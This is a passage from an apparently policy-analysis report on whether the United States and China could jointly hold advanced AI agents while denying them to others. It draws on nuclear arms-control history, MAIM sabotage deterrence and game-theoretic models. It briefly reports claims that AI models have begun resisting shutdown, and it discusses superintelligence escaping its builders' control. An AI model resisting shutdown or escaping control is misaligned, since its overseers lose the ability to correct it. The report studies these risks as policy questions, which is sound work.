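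The essay nevertheless proposes several agreements for the interval. The two countries would promise not to target each other's civilian infrastructure. When either side's new model crossed a defined threshold above the state of the art, a pause would give defenders time to catch up. Selected Chinese firms could test their code with Mythos, under the control of Anthropic's engineers. Washington and Beijing would also declare a joint interest in keeping the most dangerous capabilities from non-state actors, partly through hardware safeguards.

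The last proposal is awkward for the parity view because, on that view, rivals cannot jointly deny agents to others until they are equal. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish outsiders that have a great-power patron from those that don't. Neither country gives up much by denying agents to a terrorist group, which has no such patron, but denying them to Japan or Pakistan would require one of the two to refuse a friendly state.

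*Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, an essay from the Institute for Security Studies' African Futures and Innovation programme, calls parity "likely a prerequisite" for progress in governing AI. It points out that nuclear weapons were used only while a single country had them. Once the Soviet Union achieved parity, fear of mutual destruction prevented further use and led the superpowers to build a system of non-proliferation and inspection. The essay therefore welcomes China's progress in AI, though it warns that effective governance may come only after a major crisis.

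Both essays assume that only equals can share a privilege, but they disagree about whether China has reached parity. *Before parity* expects China to catch up later. African Futures and Innovation puts the gap at seven months and regards that as essentially parity. Whether seven months is a small gap depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubles once a year, a state seven months ahead is about one and a half times as capable as its rival. If AI systems take over the research and capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 128 times as capable. These rates are invented, but faster progress could turn parity into domination even if the gap stayed at seven months.

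### Mutual sabotage as a substitute

Nuclear parity lasted because the victim of an attack could still have hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a race to AGI offers no such protection. If the winner can control its AGI, it will dominate the loser in every field and leave it unable to retaliate. If the winner loses control, the loser suffers the catastrophe too. The leader's own vulnerability would therefore have to restrain it before it wins.

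In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of sabotage could deter states from seeking dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. They called this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of nuclear strategy. No state would try to gain dominance this way because it would know that its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded.

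Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even make its rivals' nuclear forces useless. No rival could rely on promises that it wouldn't use this power. The most likely route to such power is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all the work of designing better AI systems. This could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, or end with nobody in control. Other powerful states would therefore see a recursion as a threat to their survival. They could disrupt it because the leading projects depend on huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury, companies with lax security, and supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years.

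The attacks would follow an *escalation ladder*. A state might begin by secretly degrading a rival's training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to discuss which projects would provoke an attack, to accept inspections, and to avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that a rival thinks they are preparing to seek dominance.

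A state can wreck a rival's AI project with missiles, hackers or spies, even if its own AI is worse, and China has all three. Mutual sabotage could therefore give two states something close to mutual vulnerability before their AI reaches parity. *Before parity* makes the related point that China's incentive to sabotage grows the further behind it believes itself to be.

*Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence and competitiveness with non-proliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other outsiders. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, calls deterrence the linchpin of the plan. Two governments have little reason to cooperate on non-proliferation while each expects the other to seize dominance, since a state that fears subjugation by its rival is unlikely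 to worry more about a terrorist group. And if one state did win dominance, it could keep these capabilities from everyone else without help. Deterrence also depends on non-proliferation, because the two powers would have to watch, and perhaps attack, each new country with a serious AI project.

MAIM still falls well short of a condominium, because it would stop both states from building superintelligence and leave them to share only less capable AI. That might include AI agents, but agents would also carry out a recursion. A government could start one by assigning thousands of its existing agents to AI research. Each holder would therefore have to monitor how the other used its agents as well as whether it kept them from third parties.

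### The objections and the replies

The strongest doubts are about whether a state could tell when to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, points out that progress towards automated research is gradual, so a rival can advance by steps too small to justify an attack. A model that is good at ordinary programming is also likely to be good at AI research. Even its developers can't reliably predict its abilities, and a foreign government has to judge them from a distance. MIRI also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to make the threat.

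Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never said exactly how destructive, and no rival has tried to find out. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and respond, and that governments could clarify their thresholds as they talked. The comparison with infrastructure is limited, because everyone notices when a power grid fails, but a recursion could begin inside a data centre with no change visible from outside. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the estimate of months or years, which MIRI disputes.

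A state with poor information about its rival may decide to strike early. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid attention and could start a war over a misreading. Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear stability. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes a first strike the normal response to a threatening project. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference but reply that fear and poor information would tempt states to attack in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that agreed warnings and small early steps would make the temptation less dangerous. Their reply is persuasive if the alternative is an unregulated race, but it doesn't show that MAIM is safer than an arrangement in which states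 promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China renounce attacks on each other's AI, gather better intelligence, stay roughly level in AI development, and protect their data centres by hiding, dispersing and defending them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry and draw on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry. The other side of this dispute, which wants to keep data centres vulnerable, appeals to the Cold War too.

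Whether protecting data centres would calm both sides depends on how suddenly a decisive advantage could arrive. Mazarr expects superintelligence to develop in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would let one state dominate. If he is right, well-protected data centres would be calming, but if recursive self-improvement could produce a sudden leap, they would shelter whoever was making it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that once AI projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain to deter them, which would be dangerously unstable.

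Sabotage might also achieve too little. MIRI notes that developers can return to a copy saved before the attack, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises on AI rivalry, participants playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and development slowed but did not stop. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr 2025), as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, adds that a state that gives up its programme is about as badly off as one that loses it to an attack, so the threat may not persuade anyone to stop.

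The threat could also not be credible. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. A state that expects attacks has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and if it continues anyway, it reveals its intentions. A reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, in defence of *Superintelligence Strategy*, says that a state is endangered by the gap between its AI and its rival's, rather than by how capable either is. On that reasoning, even stealing the leader's model counts as sabotage, because it narrows the gap. This version of the idea is the most useful for joint possession,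 because two holders need to keep their capabilities equal more than they need to stop developing them. But it would require them to spy on and obstruct each other while cooperating against everyone else. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a regime of threatened sabotage may arise by default if sabotage is easy enough. It is much less clear that joint denial would follow.

### Unequal partners and racing equals

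Unequal rivals cooperated in the nuclear age, which counts against the view that only equals can share a privilege. In *Article Review Forum 68*, the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich asks how the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in the 1950s and the partial test ban of 1963 fit Coe and Vaynman's account. Both are a problem for the parity view too, because the United States was still far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear forces. A defender could reasonably say that the Soviet Union was already strong enough to do terrible damage, but that would concede that rivals need only be vulnerable to each other, not equal. The NPT also gives Britain, France and China the same legal status as the United States and Russia, which have vastly larger arsenals.

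A weaker version of the view is still consistent with this evidence. Unequal rivals might agree on inspections or a limited ban, but the leader would keep arming its own friends until its rival could make doing so dangerous. This fits Nuti's account fairly well and would also explain why *Before parity* can recommend a joint stand against terrorists now and leave comprehensive governance for later.

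Equality has not stopped rivals from racing, either. Julia Macdonald, in the same forum, asks why the United States and the Soviet Union kept building such large arsenals after each could already destroy the other. Mazarr adds that both explored forces capable of a first strike. The two countries still cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons, so a race between the holders doesn't automatically end joint denial. But neither could escape its vulnerability to nuclear attack by racing. If a holder of AI agents could escape vulnerability that way, rough equality might encourage a final sprint, because each side would have a realistic chance of winning.

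Parity also did not ensure that the superpowers enforced the rules consistently. In the late 1960s Moscow resented India's criticism of the NPT because such criticism might encourage West Germany not to sign. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, and a nuclear India might help to balance China. Nuti finds a similar pattern in American policy, and concludes that both superpowers pursued non-proliferation mainly when it did not conflict with more urgent goals.

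To test the parity view on AI, its defenders would have to say beforehand what level of capability or vulnerability counts as parity. Otherwise they could explain any agreement by saying that the rivals were equal enough, and any failure by saying that they weren't. The clearest evidence against the view would be an agreement in which Washington and Beijing denied AI agents even to their own friends while China was well behind and had no practical way to disable American projects. If both governments instead accepted for several years that each could wreck the other's AI, but still enforced nothing together, that would show that mutual vulnerability isn't enough to produce joint control. A joint declaration against terrorists would be weak evidence either way, since even *Before parity* predicts that unequal rivals can manage that much.

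## The view that rivalry breaks the arrangement from inside

Pessimists about joint possession worry that the arrangement could break down later, even if the two rivals are equals and equally afraid of AI agents spreading when they agree to deny them to everyone else. For years, each would face the only other state with agents, and nobody could force either to keep its promises. Either holder might secretly seek dominance, refuse the inspections that would show it wasn't doing so, or give agents to a friendly state for fear that the other would do so first.

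### Promises that a stronger state can break

War destroys things both sides want, so it is puzzling that governments that understand the odds ever fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement both would prefer to fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why they may fail to reach it even when neither is mistaken about the other. They face a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because a party that grows stronger cannot bind itself to keep it.

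Suppose that one state is strong now but a rival is catching up. To persuade the strong state not to attack, the rival has to offer it at least as much as it could win by fighting. The rival can hand over some of this today, but the rest has to come later, when the rival will be strong enough to refuse. The strong state foresees this and attacks while it is still stronger. Powell shows that bargaining breaks down in this way when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could win by force.

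He applies the condition to Fearon's model of preventive war. The rising state would win a war today with probability p and a war tomorrow with probability p + Δ. War destroys a fraction d of whatever the two are fighting over. If both care a great deal about the future, the declining state attacks when

Δ(1−d) > d.

In this model, a declining state attacks when it would lose more by waiting than by fighting. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the state attacks once its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough to make it attack, which may partly explain why nuclear-armed rivals have been so cautious. But if a cyberattack on data centres could settle the contest while destroying only 5 per cent of what is at stake, a shift of little more than 5 points would be enough. By this reasoning,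 the limited, less destructive attacks that mutual sabotage relies on would also tempt a declining state.

More information doesn't necessarily help. As Powell points out, the British government in the 1930s was unsure how far Hitler meant to go. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the government grew more confident that it understood him, and so less willing to accommodate him.

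The speed of change matters more. Powell also discusses rivals that bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights. In the model he examines, the state making concessions doesn't fight as long as each small concession shifts power only slightly, even though each one weakens it and invites the next demand. War comes when a small concession makes power jump, and in Powell's modified version the jump has to be at least d/(1−d). If AI agents improved in small steps that both holders could see, the holders could keep adjusting their terms, but a sudden leap in capability would leave them no time to adjust.

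### The repeated game with a decisive advantage

The earlier game gave each holder 3 points a round while both enforced the denial, and gave a cheat 5 points once and 1 point a round afterwards. Suppose now that a holder that defects has a chance q of winning a decisive advantage worth 10 points a round for good. If it fails, the arrangement collapses and it gets 1 point a round as before. After the first round, it can therefore expect 10q + (1−q), or 1 + 9q, in each later round. Enforcing is at least as good as defecting when

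3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ(1+9q)/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives

3 ≥ 5(1−δ) + δ(1+9q),

which rearranges, as long as q is below 4/9, to

δ ≥ 2/(4−9q).

If the chance of a decisive advantage, q, is zero, the discount factor has to be at least 0.5 for the deal to hold, as before. If q is one in ten, it has to be at least 0.65. A holder with a discount factor of 0.9, easily patient enough in the original game, defects once q passes about 0.20. Above 2/9, or about 0.22, a holder defects however patient it is.

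Patience normally supports cooperation because patient players care more about the future benefits they would lose by cheating. Here, the reward for cheating also comes in future rounds. An extremely patient holder ignores the first round and compares 3 points a round from enforcing with 1 + 9q from defecting. Defecting is better when q exceeds 2/9. That threshold depends on invented numbers, and it would be one half if the decisive advantage were worth 5 points a round instead of 10.

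A holder could also defect without wanting to dominate anyone. If it believes the other holder has a good chance of winning a decisive advantage, it will expect the other to try. If it enforces the arrangement alone, it gains nothing in the first round and may be subjugated afterwards, so it does better to seek the advantage first. Even a false belief that AI could be decisive can therefore break the arrangement.

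### Inspectors who see too much

Inspection is the obvious remedy. Coe and Vaynman (2019), who also put forward the hopeful view, show in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that perfect monitoring can protect a deal against any temptation to cheat, provided that it reveals nothing else of military value. If the other side sees cheating the moment it begins, the cheat gets no head start. The two sides then run the same race they would have run without a deal, but the deal has spared them the costs of racing until then.

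This result resolves much of the commitment problem, but it assumes that a race always lowers the two sides' combined payoff. In the game above, a holder that wins a decisive advantage gets 10 points a round, while two holders that enforce together share only 6. A holder that thought it was likely to win might prefer an open race to any agreement, however good the inspectors were.

Coe and Vaynman's main concern is that real inspectors do learn other things. In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. Each round of secret work succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails, the monitoring state notices it with probability τ. The work uses up resources worth k. Success is worth G more to the cheat than being caught and punished, and S is the total gain from having a deal instead of the punishment. A deal can keep the first state honest if

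δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The faster a secret programme could succeed and the more its success would change the balance of power, the higher τ has to be. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. They also set a maximum, the security requirement, because closer inspection improves the monitoring state's prospects in a fight, for example by showing it where to strike. Beyond some point, that state would rather attack than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible.

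Iraq, for example, had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. A search of his palaces would have exposed his security measures while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it had weapons to hide, and the inspections never reassured them enough to prevent the 2003 war.

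The great powers faced the same trade-off between the world wars. They agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the dockyards. They never agreed to limit air forces, because only intrusive inspections could show whether an aircraft factory was producing for airlines or for war. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had dwindled.

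AI agents are more like aircraft than battleships. An inspector checking whether a Chinese data centre was secretly building a stronger agent could also learn how to attack the building, what the army used the centre for and how the existing models worked. Coe and Vaynman expect this trade-off between verification and security to be harsher for closed states, where even routine facts about the economy or the armed forces may be secret, so China would have more to lose from inspections than the United States. Beijing might therefore refuse inspectors even if it had no hidden programme, and Washington might wrongly conclude that it had one, as it did with Iraq.

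Careful design can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites anywhere, at any time, then realised it couldn't accept this itself. Its later proposal allowed inspectors into only one production facility, where a sensor would detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had decided that their generals were hiding incompetence more than military secrets. These changes led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles. An equivalent for AI would have to detect a forbidden training run without exposing the model or the other work in the building.

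An inspection system may be easier to design for a ban than for joint possession. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how a technology's civilian uses affect efforts to control it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), who summarize that work in *The Manhattan Trap*, say control works best when the military version looks different from the civilian one and a country has not yet built the technology into its army and economy. Two powers that both held advanced agents would probably use them in both, so inspectors would need access to places where secrets are kept.

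On the other hand, a ban leaves less room for error than joint possession. Coe and Vaynman observe that limiting a capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden bombs matter much less when a state already has a hundred. Two states that both hold advanced agents might tolerate a small violation that would ruin a ban. That holds only if each extra agent adds less to a state's power than the last, as with warheads. If agents can improve other agents, each extra one might add more.

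The trade-off also affects some of the holders' promises more than others. Each could see from public evidence whether the other was imposing sanctions or blocking chip exports. To check whether the other had given agents to a client state, a holder might inspect the client, which would put the client's secrets at risk more than the holders'. The promise not to seek a secret lead would be the hardest to verify, because the evidence would be on a holder's most sensitive computers. But a holder that refused inspections could later allow them. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leaders or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

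### Why both superpowers shared nuclear technology

A holder could also break the arrangement by sharing agents just to keep its allies loyal. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union gave up secrecy and began supplying nuclear technology to other countries, including France and China. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Colgan and Miller, 2019) attributes this to their competition for followers. Soviet "competitive shaming", or trying to embarrass a rival in front of its followers, led the United States to set up Atoms for Peace, a programme meant to strengthen its clients' loyalty and attract new ones. The Soviet Union responded with its own technology programme to try to outbid the United States.

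Colgan and Miller argue that the same competition then pushed the superpowers to cooperate on the International Atomic Energy Agency, because nuclear sharing threatened their dominance over the countries they were supplying. This is a reasonable answer to the pessimists, since the superpowers noticed the danger and acted on it. The answer is tentative, though, because *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* only probes whether the explanation is plausible.

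In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Gheorghe gives less credit to this early cooperation. The agency had little authority because many members would not open their facilities to it. The Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies refused, saying Western powers might exploit what the inspectors learned, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. She also explains Atoms for Peace differently. Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden knew how to build nuclear facilities and had few qualms about selling them. Washington and Moscow entered the market because they had failed to stop the trade and hoped to influence what buyers received.

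### When suppliers compete and when they hold back

In Gheorghe's theory, suppliers compete to sell to a country that wants nuclear weapons, so they lower their prices, offer better equipment and ask fewer questions about its use. The great powers can stop this by organising the suppliers into a cartel whose members follow the same rules and refuse to sell the most dangerous items. Threats against the buyer are a poor substitute, because a country under sanctions can still buy from a willing seller, and one whose facilities are bombed can buy replacements.

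In her account, whether the great powers manage to organise a cartel depends on how many of them there are and how intensely they compete for security. A single dominant power is best placed because it has no rival to consult. Two great powers can do well if their rivalry is mild, since each can control the suppliers in its own camp, but if it is intense, each has reasons to undermine the other's efforts. The prospects are worst when there are several great powers in intense rivalry.

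India took advantage of the competition. In 1955, while the United States was arranging to supply a research reactor, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials did not tell the Americans whether they had reached a deal there, and later described what the Soviets could offer. They also played Western allies off against one another. France had agreed in 1951 to work on a reactor with India. Britain worried about falling behind and supplied the designs for a better one. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium it had made with a Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology.

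Neither superpower wanted India to have a bomb. Gheorghe finds that each was keen to sell India nuclear technology partly because it feared the other would do too little to prevent one. AI holders could make the same mistake. Washington might reason that a country about to receive a Chinese agent would be safer with an American one under American supervision. If Beijing reasoned the same way, the two could spread agents while each believed it was containing them.

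India's test shocked the superpowers into acting. Relations between them had much improved, and in 1975 they began working together to create the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a cartel that restricted sales of plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Members could still sell reactors, on stricter terms. Gheorghe counts ten states that had acquired nuclear weapons by 2014. Seven did so between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one, North Korea, after the Cold War. South Africa, also among the ten, gave its weapons up.

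Those totals are weaker evidence than they look. The first seven include the United States and the Soviet Union, and the first period is almost twice as long as the second. Excluding the superpowers, one new nuclear state appeared every six years before the cartel and one every eight years in the rest of the Cold War, a modest slowdown. Better evidence is that sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975, and that the number of states seeking weapons, or the ability to build them quickly, dropped from a dozen in the late 1970s to one in 2014.

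The period of American dominance also complicates the theory. *The Rise of the Autocratic Nuclear Marketplace* (2022) notes that Russia overtook the United States as a supplier of civil nuclear technology after the Cold War. Nuclear weapons still spread slowly, so great powers can apparently compete hard for civilian customers as long as they agree on what nobody may sell.

For AI, the equivalent would be to compete in selling AI services while withholding agents. This would give the holders a peaceful way to win clients, and it is the best reply to the worry that competition for clients will wreck the arrangement. But the nuclear cartel could withhold a few kinds of large plant that a reactor buyer didn't need, whereas good AI services could help a client build the agents being withheld. And by Gheorghe's reasoning, two great powers in intense rivalry would struggle to enforce any line between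 services and agents. The superpowers formed their cartel thirty years into the nuclear age, when their rivalry had eased.

### The case for refusing any agreement

Some American analysts conclude that Washington shouldn't seek such an arrangement. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026), Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours AI controls because it is behind and intends to cheat. They expect that American companies would obey a treaty because American courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The treaty would then slow everyone else and help China catch up.

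Dodge and Hochberg also regard AI as a poor subject for arms control. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. They therefore prefer what this report calls hegemony to a condominium. They want the United States to deny advanced AI to China and China's allies on its own, through strict controls on chips, cloud computing, software and the movement of skilled people, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible.

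Unequal detection of cheating is a serious problem for joint possession. In the repeated game, each holder discovers the other's breach equally quickly. If a free press and independent courts exposed American cheating within one round while Chinese cheating stayed hidden for three, China would need to be far more patient than the United States for the deal to hold.

Dodge and Hochberg's historical argument is less convincing. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles as proof that arms control fails against a determined adversary, but they acknowledge that the other powers knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond. Coe and Vaynman add that even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that the intrusive inspections in Germany had worked. Versailles shows that detection is useless without enforcement, and unilateral controls face the same danger.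 Dodge and Hochberg report that restricted chips have leaked through Singapore and that Chinese organisations have sought access to them through cloud services. They also state that AI makes verification impossible, but they do not examine inspection methods, and they disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote that section.

Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that American control over the crucial inputs will last another five to ten years. If China caught up after that, the United States would have to accept it as a second holder after a decade of trying to keep it out. They recommend building the most advanced AI models as quickly as possible, although they worry that models have begun to resist being shut down and call it incredibly important to control the spread of the most advanced ones.

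### Whether a decisive advantage is worth winning

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that other states know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that this position is self-defeating. They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow.

As in the case for mutual sabotage, a threatened rival might attack the project before it was finished. If the leader finished first, it would face a high risk of losing control of the system, because only extremely rapid improvement in AI could produce such a lead, and that would leave little time to develop safeguards. A system able to defeat any army could also destroy the state that built it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their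 own country, which could end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma* rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side prefers to cooperate if the other will, and defects only out of fear that it won't, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by defecting whatever the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back with probability p gets 10p on average by holding back and 2p + (1−p) by racing, so it should hold back if p is greater than 1/9. Inspections would be enough in this example if they convinced each state that its rival's chance of holding back was above 1/9.

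That result depends on giving the winner of the race only 2 points. In the repeated game, the winner gets 10 points a round and two cooperating holders get 3 each, which turns the trust dilemma back into a contest. Whether the arrangement can survive then depends on how much the dangers reduce the prize. If a holder that wins a decisive advantage loses control of its AI with probability r, and losing control is worth −10 points a round, the average prize falls from 10 to 10 − 20r. With a discount factor of 0.9 and r = 0.1, the arrangement can survive as long as a defector's chance of winning is below about 0.25, compared with 0.20 when r is zero. If the defector has an even chance of winning, r must be at least about 0.27 for the arrangement to survive.

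The argument therefore answers the commitment problem for leaders who think they would probably lose control of what they built, or who see a large risk of war or a coup. It does little to restrain leaders who put the danger at a few per cent. Katzke and Futerman's own example shows this. In it, an American government believes there is a 10 per cent chance that its superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. A government concerned only with survival would go ahead. To change its mind, inspections would have to bring its estimate of the chance that China will build one below 10 per cent.

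Katzke and Futerman's strongest point against a race is the threat of attack. In Powell's account of preventive war, fear drives a declining state to strike, and that fear also gives the rising state a reason not to provoke it. But a rival can attack a project only if it detects it in time. Katzke and Futerman think that a project to build superintelligence would need data centres too large to hide, though they concede that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could change this.

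Katzke and Futerman propose that neither country build superintelligence, and they doubt that states could control AI in general. Under a joint arrangement, both countries would keep advanced agents, which may be only a few steps from superintelligence. They could promise never to use those agents to develop it. To trust that promise, each country would need to know what the other's agents were working on, including those in its military laboratories.

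## What United States–Soviet cooperation against nuclear spread shows

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together for more than thirty years to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, while aiming their own at each other. All three views of joint possession draw on this history, so it helps to state first what each would lead us to expect.

| View | When cooperation starts | Whom it binds | Where it fails |
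|---|---|---|---|
| A shared interest is enough | Once both superpowers have seen the trouble that nuclear-armed allies cause | Everyone, including each superpower's own allies | Where too many countries resist at once |
| Only equals can share | Once each superpower can do the other serious damage | Everyone, since any new nuclear state could start a war that reaches both | Before that point, or if one side escapes its vulnerability |
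| Rivalry breaks it from inside | When relations are calm | Mainly countries that neither superpower values | Where a client is useful against the other superpower, and whenever tension rises |

### An agency that asked little of either side

The first joint institution came earlier than the first two views would suggest. In February 1956, delegates from twelve countries, including the Soviet Union, met in Washington to negotiate the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded the following year. At the time of the meeting, France had not yet tested a bomb, China had barely begun its programme, and the Soviet Union was far from parity with the United States.

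In Maddux and Macdonald's forum, Elisabeth Roehrlich writes that Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, told a meeting of American officials shortly before the talks that American policy should give priority to efforts to "prevent, retard, or minimize" other countries' weapons programmes. But the hundreds of pages of records from the conference that settled the statute later that year contain the word "proliferation" only once, in a warning about how much paper the new agency would produce. The agency's members wanted to promote atomic energy, and many of them kept its inspectors out.

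The IAEA therefore shows that unequal rivals could agree on an institution when it required little of them, but not that they were ready to deny nuclear weapons to their friends. Coe and Vaynman argue that until well into the 1960s, each superpower still saw advantages in letting certain clients acquire them.

### Washington's approach to Moscow about China

The first attempt at stronger cooperation failed. China began its bomb programme in 1955 with Soviet help. Moscow promised a sample bomb and plans for a plutonium complex, but the aid agreement began to break down in 1959, and the Soviets never delivered the bomb. As relations between the two governments worsened, President Kennedy wondered whether Moscow might help him restrain Beijing. He raised the subject with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in June 1961, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

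Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct how the Kennedy administration considered working with Moscow to stop China's nuclear program. In January 1963, Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of the nuclear test ban talks was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. W. Averell Harriman, a senior diplomat, suggested an understanding with Moscow that would cover both Germany and China. The Soviets dreaded a nuclear-armed Germany, and Harriman thought the two superpowers could together compel China to stop, if necessary by threatening to destroy its nuclear facilities.

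The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, studied the options and reported in April. These ranged from propaganda to blockades, conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. The Chiefs thought it unrealistic for the United States to use force alone. Soviet cooperation could decide whether China surrendered quickly or the war widened, but they doubted that Moscow would offer it.

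In May, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, invited the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to talk privately about China. Dobrynin complained instead about the multilateral force, an American plan for a fleet of nuclear missiles under NATO's control, which would give West Germany and other allies a say in using them. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, then wrote a paper that set out measures against China, from Soviet diplomatic pressure to joint American and Soviet air strikes. He believed Moscow would never agree unless Washington dropped the multilateral force or changed it substantially. Kennedy was willing to consider dropping it, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

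Harriman went to Moscow in July to negotiate the test ban. Nuclear spread was publicly treated as a general issue. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* records a plan to discuss the test ban first, then "nuclear non-dissemination", then a non-aggression pact. But Kennedy privately told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it.

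Khrushchev would not discuss it. He said he couldn't isolate Beijing while France refused to join the test ban. He also predicted that the bomb would make China more restrained, because countries without one shouted the loudest. In a report from the time in Taiwan Today, Harriman says Khrushchev expected China to need "a long, long time" to build a capability of any importance and "didn't have any concern" about it.

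That was probably not the whole truth. The Soviet Union had already cut off its nuclear aid to China. In August, Moscow said publicly that it had tried more than once to persuade Beijing that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was in the interest of all socialist countries, according to an American analysis posted by the National Security Archive. But a Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping had just broken off talks in Moscow, and some Soviet leaders were unhappy about the quarrel. Burr and Richelson conclude that Khrushchev could not have discussed action against a fellow socialist state without serious political damage at home.

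American officials kept looking for ways to act, planning air attacks and discussing commando raids with Taiwan. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes their interest in arranging a bombing with Moscow and passing it off as an accident. But Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia, and that attacking without Moscow would be politically ruinous. In September 1964, President Johnson and his advisers ruled out an unprovoked unilateral attack and decided to try Moscow once more. Dobrynin told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had "no importance" for either superpower.

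Before China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, the Americans expected it to use plutonium, which they thought a plant at Baotou was making. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that American analysts believed was unfinished. An attack concentrated on Baotou might therefore have started a war without stopping the bomb. Two holders of AI agents could make the same mistake if they had to decide which of a third country's data centres was training a forbidden system.

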